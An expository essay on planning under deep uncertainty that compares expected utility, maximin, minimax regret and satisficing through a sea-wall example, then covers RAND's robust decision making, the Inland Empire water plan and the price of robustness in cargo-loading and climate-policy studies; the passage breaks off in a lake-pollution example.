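# Planning without a reliable forecast: robust, adaptive and option-preserving strategies, what they cost, and what they imply for superintelligence

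## How to choose when no forecast can be trusted

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how to choose an action when its result depends on facts the chooser does not have. The standard method is to forecast the future, then pick the plan that does best if the forecast is right. Such a plan is forecast-optimal. Few methods do better when forecasts are good, but when they are poor, a plan that closely fits one expected future may do badly in others. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, economists and engineers have developed other ways to choose. A robust plan does acceptably well over a wide range of futures, though it may be best in none of them. A "future" here means one complete set of assumptions about how the world turns out, against which a planner can test a plan. An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, what to watch, and what to change when a set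 signal appears. An option-preserving plan gives up something today in exchange for the right, but not the obligation, to act later.

Some researchers would go further and stop seeking forecasts for certain problems. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on a problem like climate change, and that analysts should aim at better decisions instead. Whether that is good advice depends heavily on what a plan gives up by not relying on a forecast, and on which alternatives the plan is compared with.

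### Risk and deep uncertainty

Most of this work rests on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, as an insurer does, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with any others, as most business judgments are. People less often quote his concession that the distinction makes no difference to how someone facing a single isolated case acts, because that person turns an opinion into something like a probability and acts on it.

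Forty years later, the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg found that many reasonable people do not behave that way. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations, which he called ambiguous, where people choose deliberately and consistently but no set of probabilities fits their choices. The difficulty is that the information about the odds may be thin, unreliable or contradictory.

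Planners now mostly use the term deep uncertainty. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how much the various outcomes matter, or what outside conditions will be. People in that position can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. Because the definition includes disagreement, a council can be deeply uncertain even if every member holds firm probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of the models that join climate science to economics, uses a narrower definition, in which nobody can assign a particular probability distribution across the models, scenarios or parameter values.

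### Three sea walls, four rules

An invented example shows how the main decision rules work. A coastal town must build a sea wall now, and the sea may rise a little, a moderate amount or a lot. The town can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one later. The third design includes an option, as defined above. The costs, in millions, include construction, any later works and flood damage.

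| Plan | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Raisable wall | 15 | 35 | 65 |

If the town forecasts a low rise and trusts the forecast, it builds the low wall.

Expected utility is the textbook rule for a town that has probabilities. The planner gives each future $s$ a probability $p(s)$, gives each result a utility $u$ (a number for how good the chooser finds it), and picks the plan $a$ with the highest value of

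$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s).$$

If every million matters equally, maximizing expected utility means choosing the wall with the lowest expected cost. If the chance of a medium rise is 20% and the chance of a high rise is $p$, the expected cost is $16+90p$ for the low wall, $19+50p$ for the raisable wall, and 50 for the high wall in every case. The low wall is cheapest when $p$ is below 7.5%, the raisable wall between 7.5% and 62%, and the high wall above that. Expected utility can also account for disaster. If a bill of 100 would bankrupt the town, the planner can give that result a very low utility, so a good part of the caution that people credit to robust methods can be expressed in a utility function.

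The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule that uses no probabilities. The planner looks only at the worst result of each plan and picks the plan whose worst result is best. The usual name is maximin, because with gains one maximises the minimum; with costs $C(a,s)$ one picks the plan that achieves

$$\min_a \max_s C(a,s).$$

The worst bills are 100, 50 and 65, so the town builds the high wall, which has the lowest. Cai says this method often produces decisions that are too conservative, and the table supports that. The high wall costs the town 35 more than the raisable wall after a low rise and 15 more after a medium one, and saves it 15 after a high one.

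Leonard Savage, also a statistician, suggested in 1951 that planners should look at regret: the gap between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best available plan would have cost in the same future,

$$R(a,s) = C(a,s) - \min_b C(b,s).$$

The lowest cost is 10 after a low rise, 35 after a medium one and 50 after a high one. Subtracting each figure from every cost in its column gives the regrets. The planner then picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

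| Plan | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| High wall | 40 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Raisable wall | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Minimax regret favours the raisable wall by a wide margin, and all the town gives up if the low forecast comes true is 5.

Satisficing, an idea that goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon, drops the search for a best plan. The planner sets a threshold $T$ that counts as good enough and asks in what share of the $n$ futures each plan meets it:

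$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{s : C(a,s)\le T\}.$$

With a budget of 50, the high wall passes in all three futures and each of the others passes in two. With a budget of 49, the high wall passes in none. With a budget of 35, the raisable wall does best, passing in two futures while the low wall passes in one. The rule suits problems with a hard limit, and McPhail and colleagues give the example of a city whose water supply has to meet demand. If the threshold is only an arbitrary round number, the result may be an artefact of that choice.

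The four rules therefore pick three different walls from the same table. McPhail and colleagues trace such disagreements to three steps in the calculation: whether the planner works with raw results, regrets or pass marks; which futures count (maximin uses one per plan, an average uses them all); and how the planner combines the remaining numbers. The rules can disagree only when the ranking of the plans changes from one future to another. If one wall cost less than another in every column, all four rules would rank it at least as high.

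Under minimax regret, adding a plan that the town rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose a consultant adds a fourth plan, to abandon the waterfront, which costs 120 after a low or medium rise but only 20 after a high one, because a national relocation fund would then pay most of the bill. The town would reject this plan because its maximum regret is 110. But the plan lowers the best achievable cost after a high rise from 50 to 20, which raises the maximum regret of the raisable wall to 45 and leaves that of the high wall at 40, so the town now builds the high wall. Ellsberg notes in a footnote that people who decide by regret violate the requirement of a complete and consistent ordering of actions, and this switch is an example. Comparing rules by the general principles they satisfy goes back at least to *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), a memorandum for the research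 organisation RAND, which was an axiomatic study of criteria for choices made against nature rather than an opponent.

### Three things to compare a plan with

In the example, 5 is one measure of the cost of robustness. Claims about this cost rest on at least three different benchmarks, which are often mixed.

The simplest benchmark for a hedged plan is the plan that would be best if the forecast came true, with both judged in that future. If the town expects a low rise and gets one, the raisable wall costs 15 and the low wall would have cost 10. The extra 5 is like an insurance premium. If the forecast is wrong, the raisable wall saves 5 after a medium rise and 35 after a high one. People arguing for or against hedging tend to quote only the figure that suits them, but a fair comparison needs both the premium and the savings, along with some estimate of how often the forecast is wrong.

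A planner can also compare a plan with the one that has the lowest expected cost under the true odds. If the odds are 75% low, 20% medium and 5% high, an adviser who knows them, but not which future will come, builds the low wall at an expected cost of 20.5. The raisable wall has an expected cost of 21.5, so robustness costs 1. If the odds are 60%, 20% and 20%, the raisable wall has the lowest expected cost, at 29 against 34 for the low wall and 50 for the high one, so robustness costs nothing. Under deep uncertainty nobody can calculate this benchmark for a real decision, but an experimenter can calculate it in a simulation because they set the odds.

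The clairvoyant, finally, knows the actual future before choosing, and pays 10, 35 or 50 as the case may be. The regret table measures the distance to this benchmark. It is a very demanding one, since even the adviser with perfect odds falls short of it, and the adviser's average shortfall is what a perfect forecast would be worth to the town. So regret above zero is no sign of a bad plan. (Where the same choice comes round many times, researchers usually add the regret up over the rounds.)

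Analysts also define the clairvoyant's choice in different ways. McPhail and colleagues use the best plan on the list of alternatives, and note that some analysts use a fixed baseline instead. Cai uses the best decision under the true model, which may not be on the list. For example, a designer who knew that a medium rise was coming might design a medium wall for 30. Measured against that wall, every regret in the middle column would grow by 5, even though the listed walls had not changed. The statements "robustness cost 5", "robustness cost nothing" and "the plan fell 15 short" can therefore all be true of the same wall.

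### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, have a serious objection to separating uncertainty from risk. On their view, a coherent agent can always assign probabilities, with or without statistics, so every uncertainty reduces to a risk and expected utility is the only decision rule anyone needs. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) gives the classic argument. Suppose someone can rank all the available acts, without gaps or cycles, and obeys what Savage called the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same result whenever a particular event occurs, what that result is should not affect which act they prefer. These conditions, with a few more technical ones, imply that the person chooses as though they had given every event a probability and were maximising expected utility, and that an observer could infer those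 probabilities from their choices.

The objection has some force in the sea-wall example. Maximin leads the town to build the high wall, which would minimise expected cost only if a high rise had a probability of at least 62% (with a medium rise still at 20%). If nobody on the council believes that, the council needs another reason to build it. It might say that a bill of 65 would hurt far more than a bill of 50, but that is a claim about utilities, which a Bayesian would readily include in the calculation. Savage, who had introduced minimax regret, firmly took the Bayesian side. In the preface to the second edition, he lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics of his day.

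Ellsberg answered with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A correct bet on one draw pays $100. Given a choice between betting on red and betting on black, most people choose red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow", which they know covers exactly 60 balls. Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet is chosen, so by the sure-thing principle it should not affect the choice, and a person who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No probabilities fit both majority choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. Some respondents changed their minds when they saw the conflict. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, thought it over and kept to their choices.

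How much does this prove? Ellsberg polled colleagues and seminar audiences, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and evidence about what thoughtful people do cannot by itself settle what they ought to do. Nor does it rescue the older robust rules. As Ellsberg points out, someone following maximin or minimax regret would be indifferent within each pair of bets, and his respondents were not. His own account is that people consult their best estimate and also ask how far they trust it. When they trust it little, Ellsberg suggests, they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than that estimate implies. His formula scores each act as

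$$\rho \times \text{(expected utility on the best estimate)} + (1-\rho) \times \text{(lowest expected utility on any reasonable estimate)},$$

where $\rho$ runs from 0 to 1 and stands for confidence in the best estimate. Suppose the town's best estimate of a high rise is 5%, but it cannot rule out 40%. On the best estimate the low wall is cheaper, at 20.5 against 21.5. At 40% it costs 52 against 39. The raisable wall then wins for any $\rho$ below 13/14, or about 93%. A little distrust is enough, because the stronger foundations are cheap compared with what they may save.

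For planning, I would put more weight on a plainer reply, which grants the Bayesian the main point.

A coherent agent can always write down probabilities, but coherence only requires that they fit together, so one councillor can coherently say 5% where another says 40%. If the council adopts 5% when the right figure is 40%, it builds the low wall and its expected cost is 13 higher than necessary. The opposite mistake costs 1. Equal weights are arbitrary too, because the answer then depends on how the futures are divided. Equal weights on the three futures above favour the raisable wall, but they favour the low wall if a modeller splits the low rise into nine variants and leaves the other two futures whole. Cai reports a similar sensitivity in work by Kelly and colleagues on solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The optimal amount depends very strongly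 on the probabilities assumed for the climate's sensitivity and for how well the technique works.

Savage names two inadequacies in the theory of decision his book had developed up to that point: the vagueness of "unsure" probabilities, and the special problems that arise when more than one person takes part in a decision. These closely match the two halves of the modern definition of deep uncertainty.

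A Bayesian can reasonably respond by averaging the estimates. A council that gives equal credence to the 5% and the 40% should act on 22.5%, and at that probability the raisable wall is the cheapest plan. Handling doubt this way will often lead to the same hedge as the robust rules. Those rules also depend on an arbitrary input, the list of futures. If the council removes the high rise from the table, the low and raisable walls tie on maximum regret, at 5 each. Whoever drew up the list has already judged some futures too unlikely to include, which is a crude probability judgment.

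In practice, the two camps can be closer than the argument suggests. To choose between the low wall and the raisable one, the town only needs to know whether $p$ is above or below 7.5%, and councillors who can't agree on a forecast may well agree on that.

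## A Californian water plan and RAND's robust decision making

The council in the sea-wall example only needed to know whether the chance of a high rise was above or below 7.5%. Robust decision making (RDM) is a RAND method for answering the same kind of question when there are too many uncertain inputs for anyone to find the threshold by hand. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis backward. Analysts start with an existing plan, search for the assumptions under which it fails, and consider how likely those assumptions are only at the end.

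Robust decision making grew out of RAND's military work. RAND's analysts had large computer models of combat that nobody could properly validate, because the wars had not happened. Such a model is a poor guide to who would win, but analysts can use it to work out what follows from a given set of assumptions. They can learn which assumptions matter by running it many times with different ones. Steven Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, called this exploratory modelling in the early 1990s. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) turned it into a general method for long-term policy.

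The RAND researchers were writing for people who had seen famous predictions fail, such as those of the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* study, and had largely given up on analysing the distant future. They advised testing strategies on hundreds to millions of scenarios and preferring a robust one, judged by the values of all the parties to the decision. When they tried this on global sustainable development, no fixed strategy proved robust, so they turned to adaptive ones.

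### How the method works

An RDM study begins with the people who have to decide. They list what they control, what they don't, and how they would judge success, and the analysts supply a model that connects the three. (RAND's name for this scheme is XLRM: X for the outside uncertainties, L for the policy levers, R for the relationships in the model and M for the measures of success.)

The computer then runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, none of which is a prediction. Lempert and his co-authors use a model to map assumptions to consequences, so an agency can often reuse one it built for forecasting.

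The next step, scenario discovery, is meant to turn the very large table this produces into something a water manager can use. The analysts mark the runs in which the plan failed. They treat each uncertain input as a dimension, so that every run is a point in a space, and look for a box (a range of values for each of a few inputs) that contains most of the failures and few other runs. The usual algorithm, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), starts with a box around every run and tries trimming a thin slice off each side, one input at a time. According to the guide to TMIP-EMAT, a software toolkit for exploratory modelling, PRIM calculates how much each trim would raise the share of failures in the box and makes the best one. It then repeats the process on the smaller box until it meets a stopping rule.

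Two numbers describe how good a box is:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all failures}}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all runs inside the box}}.$$

The starting box has 100% coverage and a density equal to the overall failure rate. Trimming raises the density, but eventually it removes failures too, which lowers coverage. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software, has an example with 882 runs, 89 of them cases of interest. The first box holds 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100%, but its coverage is only 51% and it restricts six inputs. A looser box with two or three conditions would probably catch more of the cases, along with some runs that aren't of interest, and would be much easier to explain at a public meeting. The analyst has to use judgment to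 choose between such boxes, because there is no formula for it.

Once people know where a plan fails, they can propose changes, test the new plans against the same futures, and weigh each change's benefits against what it requires. The new plans have weaknesses too, so the cycle repeats until the decision-makers choose one.

### The Inland Empire plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies wholesale water to a part of Southern California where towns are rapidly replacing farms. In 2005 it took slightly more than half its water from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. In its long-range plan that year, it aimed to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use more than sixfold. According to Uncertain Futures, a website that summarizes such studies, the agency had used standard probability methods and wanted to keep the chance of a shortage under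 7% over 25 years, but had not considered climate change.

RAND's researchers modelled the region's water system to find the conditions under which the plan would fail. Their report, *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), says that the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined projections from 21 climate models, which suggested that winter precipitation could rise by roughly 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The centre used these ranges to generate hundreds of monthly weather sequences. The researchers also varied how soon the agency would meet its recycling and groundwater goals, how much rain would percolate into the aquifer, how climate change would affect imports, and what water would cost.

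The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or grew wetter, so the researchers concentrated on 200 futures in which precipitation declined. For each future, they added the cost of supply to the cost of shortages. They priced a shortage at what the agency would probably pay for extra imports in a drought, about 2.5 times the current import cost. The agency considered the plan to have failed if the total was at least 20% above the best estimate. That threshold was $3.75 billion over 35 years, which implies a best estimate of about $3.1 billion. The 2005 plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. In one of them, the total was $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion for shortages.

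Scenario discovery traced the high costs to three conditions: a fall in precipitation of 10% or more, a fall of 3% or more in the amount that percolates into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imports than the agency expected. These conditions did serious damage only in combination. Running many futures was most clearly useful here, because a planner who started from the best estimate and changed one assumption at a time, the ordinary way to test a plan, would have seen the plan survive each change and concluded that it was sound.

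The researchers then compared the 2005 plan with eight alternatives. Four were static, adding some measures at the start and changing nothing afterwards. The other four were adaptive. The agency would track the five-year average of its reserve (available supply minus demand) and, if that fell below a set level, do more to save water and to capture storm water for the aquifer. The results for four of the nine plans were as follows.

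| Plan | Extra measures now | Later changes | Failures in 200 futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 plan | None | None | About 120 |
| 2005 plan with updates | None | If the reserve falls too low | About 30 |
| Chosen plan | Faster recycling, more storage for dry years | If the reserve falls too low | 25 |
| All enhancements | Every measure considered | None | Almost none |

In the second row, the agency keeps its existing plan but commits to monitoring the reserve and responding to changes, which eliminates three quarters of the failures. The additional measures in the chosen plan eliminate only about five more.

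Some caution is in order, because in the simulation the agency always acts when the reserve crosses the line. A real agency might argue over whether the shortfall is temporary, or lack the money when the time comes. (Flood planners have since worked out in much more detail how to choose such signals, under the name of adaptation pathways.)

### A gain without a price

Lempert and colleagues ranked the plans by how hard they would be to carry out, because no better cost data were readily available. The agency could therefore weigh difficulty against failures, but the comparison does not show how much more the chosen plan would cost than the 2005 plan.

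The number of failures is also a coarse measure of the gain. A future that costs $3.8 billion counts the same as one that costs $5.3 billion, so the drop from 120 failures to 25 does not measure how much money the agency would save or how bad the remaining 25 futures are.

There is some evidence that the premium was small or even negative. The agency expected many local measures to be cheaper than imported water, and RAND's researchers concluded that acting early would lower the agency's near-term financial costs as well as its exposure to drought. They could not quantify the staff time and political capital that an aggressive programme would use up. But if early action saved money anyway, the 2005 plan was not the best plan even under its own assumptions, and part of the improvement came from fixing an ordinary planning mistake rather than from robustness.

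The comparison also could not show one possible cost of taking extra measures now, because none of its 200 futures was wet. In its summary, Uncertain Futures includes a second way the 2005 plan could go wrong, in which the climate is wet, recycling succeeds, and the agency builds more supply than it needs. Extra measures could add to that waste.

### Would terrorism insurance save taxpayers money?

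RAND's other well-known example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress passed the Act in 2002. Insurers had to offer cover against attacks of every size, and in return the government promised to compensate them for very large losses. When the Act came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that it would cost taxpayers money.

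RAND's analysts ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs and found that two of them best separated the cases where the Act saved money from those where it did not. One was the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, about twice those of September 11. The other was the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. Fewer owners would have insurance without the Act, so letting it lapse could cost the government more if Congress tends to compensate the uninsured. Insurance Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007) reported that for conventional attacks with losses below $40 billion, the Act typically reduced these payments by more than the government spent under it.

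The two federal agencies had no way to represent uncertainty about what Congress would do, so they assumed that it would pay the uninsured nothing. According to Lempert and colleagues, assuming almost any other level of compensation would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the Act, and the RAND team believes that its analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

The conclusion could have been reversed without this method, by changing one assumption. The agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, the lowest value in the range. A Bayesian would also have avoided that mistake, since anyone who thinks Congress might pay something should expect an average payment above zero. The thousands of runs did help show which two of the 17 inputs were worth arguing about. The analysts also relied on forecasts. They used a risk-modelling company's estimates of how likely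 attacks were, and asked how wrong those estimates would have to be to change the answer.

The finding also had limits. Dixon, Lempert and colleagues (2007), in *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance*, found that the Act did little about the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They also found that requiring insurers to cover these attacks, without other changes to the programme, had little upside and could disrupt cover for conventional attacks. In a 2014 follow-up, RAND estimated that the programme saved taxpayers money for losses of up to about $50 billion, with the savings shrinking above that.

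### Who chooses the futures?

The objection that a list of futures conceals a judgement about probability also applies to the Inland Empire study. The plan's 120 failures in 200 futures don't amount to a 60% chance of failure, because the failure rate depends on which futures are in the sample. If the researchers had added 100 wetter futures, and the plan had passed in all of them, the rate would have dropped to 40% without any change in the plan or the climate. The three dangerous conditions raise the same problem. If the plan failed only when all three held, they must have held together in at least 120 of the 200 futures, but that count doesn't show how likely the combination is in California. Uncertain Futures likens the count to a rule called Starr's domain criterion, which works like the satisficing rule from the sea-wall example and in effect gives every sampled future the same weight.

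Defenders answer that the count was never meant as odds. Scenario discovery describes the conditions in which a plan does badly, and people can then judge how likely those conditions are. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what one would have to believe to choose option B over option A. A water manager would ask whether this particular combination of conditions is likely enough to justify paying for protection.

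This answer works well for scenario discovery but less well for the final comparison, where the agency chose between plans by looking at a chart of failure counts. Even so, almost any set of weights would favour adding updates to the 2005 plan, because the updates change the plan only when the reserve falls below the set level, and then they usually improve the result. The exception is a false alarm, when the agency spends money on a dry spell that was about to end. The weights matter more in deciding whether to add recycling and storage now. Those measures take effort in every future, and an agency that thought a drier climate very unlikely could reasonably leave them out.

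A harder objection is that no number of runs will test a plan against something the model leaves out. The 200 futures vary the inputs to one model of the region's water, and if that model is wrong about how the aquifer behaves, all 200 are wrong. In 2003, Lempert and colleagues hoped to handle surprises by making the set of futures wide enough that one would resemble whatever happened, at least closely enough for planning. That sometimes seems reasonable. An earthquake could cut the region's imports, and a plan that copes with a large climate-driven loss of imports may cope with that too. But an earthquake would cut supply overnight, and an agency that watches a five-year average would be slow to respond. Whether a modelled future is close enough therefore depends on the plan as well as the event.

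Defenders can fairly add that a forecast made with the same model would have the same blind spot, so the objection doesn't favor a return to forecasting. It is a good reason, though, to specify what a plan is robust against when calling it robust.

### Does it lead to better decisions?

There is little evidence on whether RDM leads to better decisions than the methods it would replace. Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008), in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers*, recorded workshops in which the Inland Empire's managers looked at the same plan using traditional scenarios, probabilities and RDM. The workshops were not a controlled experiment, and because the managers saw all three approaches, their reactions cannot show which one, used alone, would have led them to the best plan. RAND's researchers report that the analysis helped the agency build agreement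 among its ratepayers, including some who doubted climate change. This is plausible because much of the extra spending would wait until the reserve had fallen, but the report comes from the team that developed RDM.

In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) wrote that the method's impact and effectiveness still needed more extensive evaluation. By then its use had spread well beyond one agency. In a study published in 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River tested their plans on 23,508 futures. A 2025 chapter by Lempert uses the same climate policy example as the 2019 chapter, applying RDM to look for a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that would perform well across many futures.

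A direct test would require assigning different planning methods to similar agencies and following them for decades. An optimisation problem is much quicker to study, because a researcher can calculate both the robust plan and the forecast-optimal one and measure how much performance is lost by choosing the robust plan, which the Inland Empire study did not do.

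## What robustness costs: loading a cargo and cutting emissions

The Inland Empire study lacked a figure that operations researchers call the price of robustness. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025), which applies the idea to chemical plants, defines it as the performance a robust plan loses in the nominal scenario, the future that the designers treat as their forecast. In the sea-wall example, it was the extra 5 million that the raisable wall cost after a low rise.

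The term comes from *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. The oldest method of robust optimisation, from the 1970s, protected a plan against every uncertain quantity taking its worst value at once, which was safe but often sacrificed a lot of performance. Bertsimas and Sim wanted planners to be able to choose less protection and know roughly how safe the plan would still be.

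### A budget of uncertainty

One of their examples is a shipper who has to choose which of 200 items to load. Item $i$ has a value $c_i$ and an expected weight $w_i$, but its true weight may differ from that by up to $\delta_i$, which is 10% of the expected weight. The ship can carry a total weight of $b$. The shipper picks a number $\Gamma$, the budget of uncertainty, which is how many items may be at their heaviest at the same time. The load must fit whichever items those turn out to be. If $x_i$ is 1 for an item that goes on board and 0 for one that stays behind, the shipper maximises the total value $\sum_i c_i x_i$ subject to

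$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \max_{|S|\le \Gamma}\ \sum_{i\in S}\delta_i x_i \;\le\; b.$$

If $\Gamma$ is not a whole number, one further item may be partly overweight. With $\Gamma = 0$ the second term is zero, and the shipper gets the nominal plan, the best load if every weight is as expected. With $\Gamma = 200$ every item may be at its heaviest, so the plan gives the same full protection as the older method.

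A plan with a budget in between can still fail if too many items are heavy. But when the errors are independent of one another, and as likely to be up as down, they partly cancel. Bertsimas and Sim proved an upper bound on the chance of an overload, which for a large number $n$ of uncertain weights is approximately

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma-1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shipper doesn't need to know the exact distribution of the weights to use it. Because of the square root, the budget can be a smaller share of the cargo as the number of items grows. Keeping the bound at 1% takes a budget of about 24 for 100 items, 34 for 200 and 105 for 2,000.

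Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) list the results for several budgets, including the two extremes.

| Budget $\Gamma$ | Bound on the chance of overload | Value of the load | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,592 | none |
| 2.8 | 44.9% | 5,585 | 0.1% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 82.0 | 5 in a billion | 5,408 | 3.3% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Giving up the first 1.5% of value provides nearly all the safety. The other 4% only protects against an outcome that already has less than a 0.6% chance of happening. Even full protection sacrifices fairly little value here. It amounts to adding 10% to every weight, which leaves the shipper with about 9% less room, but the value falls by less than that because the items left behind are worth the least for their weight.

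Whether it is worth giving up 1.5% of the cargo's value depends on what an overload costs. The nominal load fails about half the time, so the shipper would often not collect its value of 5,592. The protected load gives up 86 and cuts the chance of an overload by about 49 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if an overload costs more than about 174, or 3% of the cargo's value. The protected load is clearly better if an overload would make the ship miss its sailing, but the nominal load may be better if a docker can simply take a crate off.

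The price also depends on how well the protection rule fits the problem. Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Weighted Limit Theorems*, looked at another family of robust rules, which use the central limit theorem to judge how large a total error is plausible. The older version limits the sum of the errors over every item on the dock. This is a weak limit, since the loaded items could all be overweight while the ones left behind are underweight, and the sum would look perfectly normal. The new version looks only at the actual load:

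$$\sum_j \mu_j x_j + z\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2 x_j^2}\;\le\; b,$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of each weight, and $z$ is about 1.64 if the shipper accepts a 5% chance of failure.

In 16,000 loading problems with that 5% limit, the new rule raised the value of the load by 20.9% on average. Its loads failed between 3.45% and 4.95% of the time on average, while the older rule's loads almost never failed, which is safer than the limit required. So a large measured loss of value may come more from the rule used than from robustness itself. The new rule needs a standard deviation for each weight, and its guarantee is only approximate when a few heavy items account for most of the uncertainty. Bertsimas and colleagues give a way to check for that once the shipper has chosen a load.

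### Emissions and the worst 1% of futures

The errors in the loading problem cancel because there are 200 of them, but errors in countries' climate forecasts don't, because every country shares one climate. If it turns out to be very sensitive to carbon dioxide, all their forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, measured the loss from choosing a robust strategy for cutting emissions. They used DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy, and added a possible shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The circulation may stop for good if carbon dioxide passes a critical level, and a shutdown costs the world 1.5% of its output on average and possibly far more.

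Four things were uncertain: climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide), how fast the economy becomes less carbon-intensive, how much damage a shutdown of the circulation would do, and whether the circulation is vulnerable at all. The researchers combined eleven values for each of the first three with two for the last, giving 2,662 futures, and treated them all as equally likely.

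They then compared ordinary expected utility with two rules that give extra weight to the worst 1% of those futures, about 27 of them. If $W$ is the total welfare a strategy produces, $E[W]$ its average over all the futures and $E[W_{0.01}]$ its average over the worst 1%, the first rule picks the strategy that achieves

$$\max\ \beta\,E[W] + (1-\beta)\,E[W_{0.01}].$$

Here $\beta$ is the planner's confidence in the best estimate, like $\rho$ in Ellsberg's formula. The second rule, safety first, maximises $E[W]$ among the strategies that keep $E[W_{0.01}]$ above a chosen floor. McInerney and his co-authors did not use the single worst future, as maximin would, because the possible damages have long tails. The worst future would get worse as they sampled more futures, so the recommended policy would depend on the sample size.

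The strategy that maximised expected utility cut emissions by about 15% in 2015, rising to 40% in 2100. The one based only on the worst 1% started at just over 20% and reached about 80% in 2100. The researchers varied $\beta$ and the floor to trace out the strategies in between, and the two rules gave the same curve.

For this curve, McInerney and colleagues rescaled welfare so that 0 and 100 are the worst and best results of doing nothing about emissions. Expected welfare stays between 86 and 89 along the whole curve, while average welfare in the worst 1% of futures rises from the high 40s to the low 60s. Most of that improvement requires giving up very little expected welfare. Near the far end, however, the curve drops off what they call a "cliff", where a small gain in the worst cases requires a comparatively large loss of expected welfare. A planner can get most of the benefit with only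 a little pessimism. With $\beta = 0.8$, average welfare in the worst 1% is already about 62, so going all the way to $\beta = 0$ sacrifices expected welfare for little further gain.

Learning lets a planner get the same protection with a smaller loss of expected welfare. In another set of runs, planners learn in 2075 whether the ocean circulation is vulnerable, and can then cut emissions faster or ease off. This hardly changes the strategies at either end of the curve, because the expected-utility planner was never very worried about the circulation and the planner who looks only at the worst 1% is mainly guarding against high climate sensitivity. A planner in the middle does change course, and reaches the same floor with noticeably higher expected welfare. For a floor of 55, the researchers valued this information at about 20% of the world's output in 2005. They acknowledge that learning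 everything in a single year is unrealistic.

That valuation also shows that a loss of expected welfare can look tiny on the chart and still be an enormous amount of money, even if it is small next to the welfare of everyone over the next few centuries. By their conversion, 20% of world output was roughly $12 trillion, yet it appears on the chart as a gap of less than three points out of 100.

Some of the gap between the optimal and the robust strategy in the 2012 study may come from dangers that its model left out. In that version of DICE, adding the ocean threshold and all the uncertainty raised the expected-utility planner's emissions cuts by only a few percentage points by 2100. Cai describes a 2016 study in which five interacting tipping points, including the Atlantic circulation and the Greenland ice sheet, raised the initial social cost of carbon (the damage done by one more unit of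 emissions) nearly eightfold. An expected-utility planner using that model would already be cutting emissions much more.

### A lake that may not recover

Five years earlier, *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared optimal, precautionary and robust plans on a much smaller problem. A town beside a clear lake wants to develop, which would add phosphorus to the water. If the phosphorus rises above a critical level, which nobody knows, the lake turns murky and may stay that way.

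ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for a university course, reruns part of the study. If $X_t$ is the phosphorus in the lake in year $t$ and $L_t$ the town's pollution, then on average

$$X_{t+1} = 0.2\,X_t + 0.1 + L_t,$$

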